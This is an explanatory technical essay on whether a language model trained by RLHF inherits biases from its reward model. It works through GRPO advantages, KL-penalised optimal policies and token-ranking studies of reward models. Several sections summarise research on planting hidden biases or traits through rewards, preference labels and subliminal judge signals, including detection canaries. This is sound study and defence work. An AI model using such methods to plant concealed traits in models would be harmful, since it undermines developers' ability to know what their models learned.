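# Whether a policy inherits a reward model's biases that its scores do not show

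## How a reward model's score trains a policy

A reward model grades a language model's answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Developers use these scores to train the language model further, making high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. The language model being trained is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could write.

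Many people assume that a policy inherits its reward model's biases. This assumption is hardest to judge when someone has inspected the scores for a bias and found nothing. The scores may contain no trace of the bias, or the inspection may have covered the wrong answers. These two cases affect the policy differently, and understanding why requires knowing how training uses a score, since it discards much of the score's information.

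### Where the scores come from

Developers usually train a policy on a reward model's scores as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, they fine-tune a pretrained language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences, typically by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and recording which one the person prefers, and fit a reward model to these preferences. Finally, they train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

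The reward model is a language model with a different output. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns its internal state into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). For a reward model, developers attach a small linear layer that turns the state at the last token into a single number. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), they often start from the same fine-tuned model that the policy starts from.

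To get from pairs to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests that gives each contestant a strength and derives the chance of a win from the two strengths. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the answers and $r$ for the score:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P$ over the pairs. Suppose the current scores are 2 and 1. If the person preferred the first answer, the loss is 0.31 and the parameters move a little to widen the gap. If the person preferred the second, the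 loss is 1.31 and the push is in the opposite direction. It is also nearly three times as strong, because it is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person didn't make (0.73 here, against 0.27 in the first case).

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score does not change any preference probability. So a score of 3.2 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

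A judge, which is a language model prompted to pick the better answer to a question, can do the reward model's job without this training. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that tells the judge to be impartial, to ignore the length and order of the answers, and to end with a letter for the winner or for a tie. Developers use judges because human preference data is expensive, but he adds that judges tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on tests of grading accuracy.

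A judge can output preference labels or scores, and recent experiments on hidden traits use both. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open language model, judges number sequences, and a second copy is the student. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge is the student's own base model, prompted to have a favourite animal ("You love elephants"), and the student is trained on its scores by reinforcement learning. Both papers study subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through training data that is unrelated in meaning to the trait.

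### One step of training

Several algorithms use scores to update the policy. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is among the easier ones to follow. GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to do mathematics.

A step begins with a prompt. The policy writes a group of answers to it, each one a random draw from its current distribution, and the reward model scores them all. GRPO then standardises the scores within the group: from each score $r_i$ it subtracts the group's mean, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the answer's advantage:

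$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $s$ is the standard deviation of its scores.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, but a group of four can illustrate the calculation. If the scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

The policy's parameters $\theta$ now move according to

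$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y_i$. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more probable. The advantage decides whether the parameters move along that direction or against it, and how far. The first two answers get a push up and the last two a push down, with the best and the worst pushed hardest. Every token of an answer carries the same advantage, so a clumsy sentence in a high-scoring answer gets its push up too. (GRPO also has a clipping rule, which cancels an answer's push once its probability has already moved beyond a set band in the intended direction. It matters only when developers make several updates on one batch of answers.)

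Now suppose the reward model adds half a point to any answer that mentions an elephant, and only answer B mentions one.

| Answer | Score without the trait | Advantage | Score with the trait | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +1.34 | 4 | +1.15 |
| B | 3 | +0.45 | 3.5 | +0.73 |
| C | 2 | −0.45 | 2 | −0.52 |
| D | 1 | −1.34 | 1 | −1.36 |

Suppose a reward model adds half a point to any answer that mentions an elephant, and one of four answers to a prompt does. That answer's advantage, which is its score relative to the mean of the four, rises, and the other three advantages fall even though their scores are unchanged. Over many prompts, this turns a bias in the scores into a habit of the policy. But if all four answers mention an elephant, every score rises by half a point and so does the mean. The advantages are then the same as an unbiased reward model would give, so the bias has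 no effect on this prompt even though it is visible in the scores.

Standardising can also work in the opposite direction, by magnifying small differences between scores. Someone reading the scores 2.504, 2.503, 2.502 and 2.501 would treat them as ties, but the GRPO formula above gives them the same advantages as 4, 3, 2 and 1. When the answers in a group are otherwise equally good, a trait that adds a thousandth of a point to the score can determine the whole direction of the update. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the same four scores produce advantages about a thousandth of the size. The effect of a small bias therefore depends partly on whether the algorithm includes this division, which is a choice unrelated to the reward model.

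An update changes parameters that the policy uses for all its answers, so changing the probability of one answer also shifts the probabilities of unsampled answers, including answers to different prompts. Some of these shifts are unrelated to the judge's trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* lists three causes of such shifts: the policy learns the required format, it sharpens toward its own typical outputs, and it drifts randomly because of sampling. A policy that favors elephants more after training therefore did not necessarily get that preference from its judge.

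### Where training leads

If the score were the only consideration, the policy could end up producing one high-scoring answer over and over, or wander off into odd text on which the reward model is unreliable. Developers guard against both with a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. The policy $\pi$ then has to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

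Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

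This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by the exponential of its score over $\beta$, then rescales with $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If the four answers above were the only possible ones and each started at 25%, then with $\beta = 1$ the best policy would give them 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. With $\beta = 5$ it would stay much closer to the starting probabilities, at 33%, 27%, 22% and 18%.

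Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$ and shows what a bias does:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Again, only score differences matter. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A half-point bonus for elephants multiplies the odds of an elephant answer over one without an elephant by 1.65 when $\beta$ is 1, and by 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The result also depends on the starting model. If the elephant answer begins at odds of one in a billion, it will still almost never appear after those odds are multiplied by 148.

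The formula gives an endpoint that actual training only moves toward. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to score, so the policy learns from a handful of samples per prompt, and training ends when the developers stop it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* takes its main measurement after 80 updates. GRPO's standardising also rescales the scores from prompt to prompt, which in effect changes $\beta$ during training. The formula is therefore a good guide to the direction of the policy's change but a less reliable guide to its size.

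Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the score and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry model. $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving a loss that contains only the policy, the starting model and the preference pairs. Minimising this loss raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

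### The inference in question

The case for inheritance, in its everyday form, is short:

1. The reward model has a trait.
2. The reward model's scores train the policy.
3. Therefore the policy acquires the trait.

Some researchers infer that a policy will inherit its reward model's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) document value differences between reward models built on different language models, and write that these show up in scores "as well as in the downstream LLMs that optimize for them". Their evidence for the claim about downstream LLMs is the list of words that score highest; the experiments in their main text train reward models but no policy. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that human raters' stress affects preference labels, and argue that the policy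 will optimise whatever the reward model has learned, including this bias. They present this argument as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, though it is a reasonable guess in both cases. It also requires the trait to appear in score differences between answers to the same prompt, and these must be answers that the policy produces. A formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues, summarised by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, states this condition statistically for one bias, a model's tendency to agree with its user. In that analysis, the direction in which the policy drifts depends on the covariance between agreement and score across the starting policy's own answers.

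Suppose a reward model scores "elephant" above "lion" when the question is about favourite animals, and developers use it to train a policy only on arithmetic, where no answer names an animal. If the score differences within every group of arithmetic answers are the same as they would be without this trait, then the advantages and updates are also the same, and the policy does not inherit the trait. But the reward model is one network, and whatever makes it favour elephants may also change its scores for some sums slightly, perhaps by a thousandth of a point, in a pattern nobody would connect with elephants. The trait would then affect the policy's updates, though an inspection of the scores would probably miss it. Whether those updates would move the policy toward favouring elephants is an open question.

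## What biases reward models have, and how they are found

A reward model will score any text as an answer to any prompt, so anyone looking for a bias has to choose which prompts and answers to score. They will miss a bias that appears only on prompts or answers they didn't choose. If the answers are very short, they can score every possible answer instead of choosing some.

### Scoring every one-word answer

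Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* and later called it "exhaustive token search". They put the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to ten open reward models and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The tokens include words, word fragments, pieces of computer code and emoji. Sorting them by score ranks every one-token answer from best to worst.

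One developer built two of the ten reward models, one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest (4.56), followed by "felicity" and other spellings of "love". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest (3.36). Slurs and words for violence filled the bottom of the Gemma-based ranking, while fragments of code made up most of the bottom of the Llama-based one.

The search also revealed unwanted biases. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score. The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with human rankings from a website where 12,515 visitors had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked around 200th out of more than 7,000 items among the visitors, but 6,591st on average among the reward models. The researchers suspect that this is a side effect of training for harmlessness, because words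 for minority groups often appear in answers that human raters reject. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive or negative each word is, the researchers found this pattern in five of the ten models on the "greatest thing" question and in eight on a "worst thing" version. They suspect that the preference comes from the pretrained model, which learned to predict common words.

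Reward models that shared a starting model tended to rank tokens alike. The starting model alone explained about 27% of the variation in how closely two rankings agreed. Rank on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, explained far more, and in a regression that included both, the starting model's contribution was small and statistically uncertain. In 2025, the evidence for the striking contrast between "love" and "freedom" was still anecdotal, since it came from two models and one question.

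### Agency and communion

In a follow-up that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, Christian and colleagues measured the pattern the anecdote had suggested, using two concepts from psychology. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists had already compiled and validated word lists for both.

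The researchers tested the same ten reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes of wording ("in a single word", "of all time"). Scoring a full vocabulary 54 times would have taken a lot of compute, so here they scored only the listed words, 263 of them for agency and communion. For each reward model and question, they ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each category.

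When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which rules out a simple preference for certain words whatever the question. The groups differed reliably but overlapped a great deal. Cohen's d was 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If both distributions are bell-shaped, a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

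A second set of word lists covered five moral concerns. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the negative questions, the difference clearly reversed only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, so part of the difference may be a preference for the words themselves.

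Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones, since their own top tokens still include more communion words than agency words.

This work required access only to the scores. All ten models were on the RewardBench leaderboard, where developers could compare how often they picked the better of two answers, but a model's position there doesn't show how it scores love and freedom. Anyone who had checked could have found the bias in the scores, but people had overlooked it.

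### Where the difference comes from

If the starting model is the source, the same difference should appear in Gemma and Llama before anyone turns them into reward models. Christian and colleagues checked this by measuring the probability that each language model gives, as an answer, to each of 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency nouns higher on the positive questions, while the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B ranked communion nouns higher. The pattern again reversed on the negative questions. The pretrained versions, which had no instruction tuning, showed the same pattern.

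A further check runs the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty backwards. For any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, one can ask which score would have turned the first into the second:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and has no effect on training. The paper defines $\beta$ differently in its formula, but the idea is the same. For Gemma and Llama, the formula gives the score that would make Gemma answer like Llama.

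Used raw, this score has a practical defect. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under one model and one in a billion under the other gets a log ratio of 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore weighted the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, $p$ and $q$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

A word that rises from 10% to 40% now scores 0.35, and the outlier token scores close to zero. A test of the measure used a copy of Gemma fine-tuned to answer with one of ten words related to authority. All ten words came out at the top of the ranking.

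For the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring token out of 85,517 was "Freedom". "Love" came second from last, ahead of only the pair of asterisks that marks bold text. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models in their sample, which ranged from one billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and with one exception the gap grew as either model got larger.

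### How much preference data removes it

The ten public reward models differ in their training data and methods as well as their starting models. To isolate the effect of the starting model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference data and settings. They used one dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another, and they saved each model every 1,000 steps to follow the bias through training.

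In the run on 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. The words whose scores changed most fit this pattern, with each model moving partway toward the other. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

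Across runs, the amount of preference data mattered much more than its source. Closing most of the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. The paper concludes that preference training cannot readily overcome biases from pretraining. That seems too strong for this pair of models, since one of the two public datasets has about 850,000 pairs.

Two other results support the conclusion better. In an exploratory run with a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, the preference for communion was even stronger than Gemma's. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models remained at the largest amount of data, and in the 77,000-pair run it seemed if anything to widen. A pair of public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, also showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method that keeps the starting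 model's word-predicting layer and penalises changes that would damage its ability to write. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that this method may well preserve the starting model's preferences too, so this case can't show whether the gap lasted because of the method or because the bias is hard to remove.

There is good evidence that reward models take on preferences from their starting models. It comes from public models, the probabilities of the underlying language models, and controlled training.

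### From word rankings to a trained policy

In the paper, Christian and colleagues also write that the highest-scoring words are those that "will be most reflected in a finetuned LLM's policy", and they treat the difference between the top-ten lists as a difference in how trained language models behave. They trained no policy, so this is a prediction. In their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues were more cautious, writing that it remained unclear how reward models, pretrained models and KL penalties interact.

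A policy learns only from the answers it produces, not from a reward model's full ranking. The Llama-based reward model that ranked "Freedom" first scored it at 3.27 and "Love" at 2.67, a difference of 0.59. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy starts out a thousand times more likely to answer "Love" than "Freedom". With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under the KL penalty would still favour "Love" by about 550 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ by 2.6 to 1. "Freedom" would overtake "Love" only if $\beta$ were below about 0.086, and real training usually stops well short of the best policy. The same reasoning applies to any policy that starts out strongly favouring some answers over others.

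In the same table of scores, "LOVE" in capitals scored 3.25, almost as high as "Freedom". A policy that already answers "Love" could therefore gain nearly as much by capitalizing the word as by switching to "Freedom". Which change happens depends on whether the policy samples "LOVE" or "Freedom" more often, and a ranking doesn't show that.

Ranks also omit the size of the differences between scores. On the "greatest thing" question, the variance of the scores ranged from less than 0.001 for one of the ten reward models to about 12 for another. Two reward models could both rank "freedom" above "love" and, under the same KL penalty, change a policy by very different amounts. GRPO's standardising removes the difference in scale, but only within each group of answers. If the policy answers "Love" every time, every advantage is zero, however the reward model scores "Freedom". The median rank of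 a whole word list is even further from what training uses, because a policy would hardly ever answer this question with most of the listed words ("capability", for instance).

Length also matters, because policies mostly write sentences and paragraphs, and a reward model gives the whole text one score. Any bias toward freedom in that score competes with accuracy, tone, format and other qualities. Christian and colleagues point to some evidence that their findings carry over to longer answers. In the 2025 study, they used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score, and for one Gemma-based model it produced a string of about twenty tokens that included the words "authentic Love". The string was ungrammatical, and no ordinary policy would write it. A search for extreme scores doesn't show which of two sensible paragraphs the reward model would score higher if one praised independence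 and the other friendship. Scoring many such pairs would be a simple test and much closer to what a policy encounters.

*One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of persistent biases in reward models, warns that a reward model may favour the style of its own starting model, and so give inflated scores to a policy built from the same model, regardless of quality. Inflation that applies equally to all of a policy's answers cancels out when training compares them with each other, so it can change the policy only where some answers are more typical of the shared style than others. By the same reasoning, a Gemma-based reward model might do little to a Gemma-based policy that already answers "Love" nearly every time. Someone who tested that policy after training could easily mistake its original preference for an inherited one.

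Some direct evidence also indicates that testing a reward model on fixed answers does not fully predict the results of training on it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained on judges, which are reward models that write out a verdict. In one comparison of judges saved at different stages of their own training, the judge with the best accuracy on fixed tests did not produce the strongest policy. In another, a policy trained on a specially trained judge reached a quality rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained for equally long on the same judge without the special training. These results concern the quality of answers and not values, but the same general problem applies to both, because the policy changes during training and its later answers may not resemble those used to check the reward model.

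Despite these objections, policies may still inherit the bias. If developers trained a policy on questions like the 54 in the study, and it sometimes gave agency answers and sometimes communion answers, the choice of reward model would very probably shift the balance in the predicted direction. The rankings don't show how large the shift would be, or whether it would occur in ordinary training, where few prompts ask for the greatest thing in the world. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise write that the size of the effect they suspect from raters' stress "remains to be measured" in actual RLHF systems.

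### Policies trained on biased reward models

Researchers have since traced other biases into a policy. In the clearest case of inheritance, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026) planted a gender bias in preference data. In their task, a model recommends one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers started with preferences for the less stereotypical recommendation and flipped them with a probability that varied between runs. They then trained ordinary neural reward models on the altered data, used these to pick the best answer to each prompt from a fixed pool, and fine-tuned language models on the chosen answers.

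The more labels the researchers flipped, the more often the resulting policy made stereotypical recommendations. The effect appeared in policies built on three different language models and spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. Policies stayed comparatively stable, however many labels the researchers had flipped, when trained with another kind of reward model, a weighted sum of scores on named criteria. One criterion penalised treating people differently by gender, but none recorded which gender benefited, so this reward model had little way to learn the stereotype.

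These conditions favoured inheritance, because every answer in the pool recommended one job or the other, so the bias directly affected which answer won. Unlike in the reinforcement learning described earlier, the policy also did not learn from its own fresh answers, and Gaebler and colleagues leave open how their results would change if it did. Still, the spread to films shows that a bias rewarded on one topic can alter a policy's choices on another.

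The effect of a planted bias can be much weaker with reinforcement learning proper. To find a way to detect whether a company had trained on private documents, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, placed a rare marker in some documents. They rigged the feedback so that the reward model would favour answers with an unusual stylistic feature, such as a particular run of emoji, when the marker was present. They then trained policies with GRPO or with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. On two datasets, the marker raised the reward model's score for the feature by 0.48 and 0.53 points. In the trained policies, it raised the feature's log-probability by only about 0.08 and 0.12, making the feature roughly 8% and 13% more probable.

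Chen and colleagues divide the second pair of numbers by the first and conclude that the policy reflects about 17 to 23% of the reward model's bias. This percentage shouldn't be taken literally, because it divides log-probabilities by points of reward, and how one converts to the other depends on the KL penalty's coefficient, $\beta$. Under the formula for the best policy, a score difference of 0.48 would shift the log odds by 0.48 if $\beta$ were 1 and by 4.8 if it were 0.1. Their measure of the reward model's bias also compares the scores of one answer under two prompts, with and without the marker, whereas training depends on score differences between answers to the same prompt.

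Their detection results don't depend on this division. For each dataset, they trained 100 policies, half with the marked documents and half without. A test that wrongly flagged at most 10% of the policies trained without them detected 67% of those trained with them on one dataset and 60% on the other. The same training procedure, repeated with different random seeds and document samples, therefore produced a detectable bias in some policies but not in others, so a single trained policy would be weak evidence either way.

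*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a design that would suit the question about agency and communion. It trains pairs of policies with GRPO from the same starting model, with the same prompts, KL penalty and schedule. One policy learns from the original reward model and the other from a version whose final scoring layer the researchers edited to reduce bias. A separate language model then checks the policies' answers for needless length, unsupported confidence and flattery. Because the two policies begin with identical preferences, a consistent difference between them after training suggests that the reward model caused it.

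As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a reward model's difference between agency and communion carries over to a policy trained on it. Suitable policies may already exist. *PoEM* (2026), which aims to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning from existing policies, uses policies trained with PPO on ten public reward models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trains four starting models on a range of reward models, with three random seeds for each combination, and measures how much the answers improve according to another reward model that stands in for the truth. Putting the 54 questions to policies like these, before and after training, would take very little compute compared with training them.

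## What it means for a score to carry no bias

Researchers found the biases described so far because they knew which answers to score. A developer often knows less, and may have only a colleague's report that a reward model's scores carry no bias. People use "carry no bias" to make at least four different claims, and only some of them, if true, would keep a policy from inheriting the bias.

### Four claims about one reward model

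Take a reward model that likes owls. For the question "What is the best bird?" it scores "The owl" half a point above "The heron", while an otherwise identical model without this liking scores the two equally. Write $r_{\text{owl}}$ for the score from the owl-liking model, $r_0$ for the score from the other, and

$$b(x,y) = r_{\text{owl}}(x,y) - r_0(x,y)$$

for the part of the score that comes from the liking. (In practice nobody has the model without the liking, and a second reward model trained from another random seed would differ in many ways unrelated to owls.) A developer wants to train a policy with the owl-liking model, on arithmetic only, and asks whether the liking matters.

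In the strongest sense, a score carries no bias when $b$ is zero for every answer the policy could write to the training prompts. This can hold for arithmetic even though $b$ is half a point for birds, so a reward model is unbiased only relative to a set of prompts and answers. The set is enormous because a language model gives a nonzero probability to almost any string of tokens.

In a weaker sense, a score carries no bias if an auditor scored a set of test answers and saw no sign of a liking for owls. Suppose the auditor drew 1,000 answers at random from the policy and could recognise every affected one. Finding none would give 95% confidence that the liking affects fewer than about 0.3% of the policy's answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* scores 256 answers in each of 80 updates per run, or 20,480 in all, and 0.3% of those is about 61 answers. Real audits can usually rule out less,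 because the policy's answers change during training and a bonus of a thousandth of a point is hard to tell from noise.

Whatever makes the reward model favour owls may also shift its scores for lists of numbers, as with the elephants and the sums earlier. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, giving a judge a favourite animal changed how it scored number lists. The developer could not rule this out by arguing that a list of numbers is unrelated to owls and cannot praise them. That argument is about what the text means, but training uses the score, so the developer would need to check the scores themselves.

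Finally, someone may have looked inside the reward model, found a pattern of activity that represents the liking for owls, and concluded that the output layer doesn't use it. The output layer is linear, so if $h$ is the internal state at the last token and $w$ is the layer's weights, the score is $w \cdot h$ plus a constant. If the direction $u$ represents the liking, adding $u$ to $h$ changes the score by $w \cdot u$, and the layer doesn't use the liking when $w \cdot u = 0$.

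Exact zeros are unlikely to arise by accident. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.2 3B, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Liking owls may also change $h$ in directions other than $u$, which a test of $u$ alone would miss. For the claim to hold, the whole change in $h$ must leave the score unchanged for every answer the policy could write, which is the same condition as equal scores.

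A reward model can still hold a preference that barely shows in a given set of scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* includes judges fine-tuned on comparisons that named two animals in the same words, with only the preference reversed. These judges kept their preference on new comparisons, but in their scores for the students' word and number lists, it was only a quarter to two fifths as strong as the original judges' preference. The preference was still present in those scores, so it does not count as an unused trait, which would have to be absent from them.

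### The screening-off argument

The case against inheritance under equal scores rests on an idea from probability theory. One variable screens off a second from a third if, for anyone who knows the first, learning the second doesn't change the probabilities of the third. Here the advantages screen off the reward model from the trained policy:

$$P(\text{policy} \mid \text{advantages}, \text{reward model}) = P(\text{policy} \mid \text{advantages})$$

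"Advantages" here means the whole rule that assigns an advantage to each answer in any group the policy might sample. The argument assumes that the reward model affects training only through its scores, and that the algorithm uses them only to compute advantages. Under these assumptions, two reward models that give equal advantages in every such group produce the same distribution of trained policies, however much they differ internally.

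Suppose a developer trains one policy with the owl-liking model and another with its counterpart, using the same starting model, prompts and random seed. Both policies write the same first group of answers. The advantages are equal, so both policies receive the same update and write the same second group. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the two runs end with the same parameters. With different seeds the final policies would differ, but they would differ just as much if both runs used the same reward model. The two reward models therefore produce the same distribution of policies over seeds, and comparing one policy from each can't test this.

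The assumption that only scores matter is about the developer's training code, and it is false for some common set-ups. The assumption that scores matter only through advantages can also fail in small ways. For example, if a developer stops training once the average score passes 4, the raw scores affect the result. Equality of advantages is the most demanding condition, because it has to hold for the answers of every intermediate policy, not just the starting model. If the policy begins adding cheerful remarks about animals to its sums at step 60, the reward models must give those answers the same advantages too.

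*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* includes an experiment that comes close to a direct test. The researchers compared pairs of runs whose judges had different favourite animals, then repeated the training with both runs using the average of the two judges' scores. The difference in the students' preferences disappeared. This was predictable, because two runs with the same reward should not differ systematically, but it is evidence that the original difference came through the scores and not from another part of the set-up.

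### Which changes to the scores are harmless

Two reward models can give different scores and still give equal advantages. Suppose one returns $r$ and the other $ar + c$, where $a$ is positive. Within a group, the mean changes from $\mu$ to $a\mu + c$ and the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $a\sigma$. The GRPO advantage becomes

$$\frac{(ar + c) - (a\mu + c)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

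which is what it was before. *MO-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training with several rewards at once, writes out this proof. The numbers $a$ and $c$ can even vary from prompt to prompt, as long as they are the same for all answers to one prompt. *SetGRPO* (2026) reports a numerical check: four changes of this kind, applied to stored groups of answers, left the training coefficients essentially as they were.

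*SetGRPO* warns that answer-specific changes may alter the coefficients, and gives them as an example of changes that disturb the order of the scores. But a change can alter the coefficients without disturbing the order. In the earlier example with elephants, a half-point bonus for one answer changed every advantage and left all four answers in the same order.

When a group has just two answers, only the order of their scores matters. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that standardising then discards the size of the gap, giving the higher-scoring answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1. A small bonus for owls has no effect on such a pair unless it breaks a tie or reverses the order. In larger groups, the bonus shifts the advantages even when the order stays the same.

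Rescaling the scores is harmless only because GRPO divides by their standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which omits this division. Under Dr. GRPO, doubling all the scores doubles the advantages and makes the KL penalty half as strong relative to them.

Developers often add several rewards together, and rescaling one of them can then change which answer has the highest total, even under GRPO. *MO-GRPO* proves this for two rewards that conflict. Suppose answer A gets 3 for accuracy and 1 for style, while answer B gets 1 and 2. A has the higher total, 4 to 3. If the style model's scores were three times as large, B would have the higher total, 7 to 6.

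Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out in general which changes to a reward leave a policy unchanged. They use a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward at each move. They define the invariances of an object computed from the reward as all changes to the reward that leave the object unchanged, and note that anything computed from that object has at least the same invariances. The screening-off argument is an instance of this, because two reward models that give the same advantages must also agree on whatever an algorithm computes from advantages alone.

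How much a reward can change without altering the policy depends on the kind of policy. For an agent that always takes a best action, Skalse and colleagues show that the reward can change in any way that keeps the same actions best. Far fewer changes leave the policy unaltered if the agent chooses better actions with higher probability but doesn't always choose the best. One of these is potential shaping, which adds a quantity that depends on the state the agent enters and subtracts one that depends on the state it leaves. If the prompt is the state and writing a whole answer is the only move, potential shaping amounts to adding a constant for each prompt. Rescaling the reward, however, can change the policy of this second kind of agent.

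A policy under a KL penalty is one of the less tolerant agents, because a bias can change what it does without making a biased answer the top-scoring one. Suppose answers A and B score 4 and 3, start out equally probable, and the owl bonus raises B's score to 3.5. A policy that always gives the top-scoring answer would choose A with or without the bonus. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under the KL penalty would give B 37% as often as A without the bonus and 61% as often with it.

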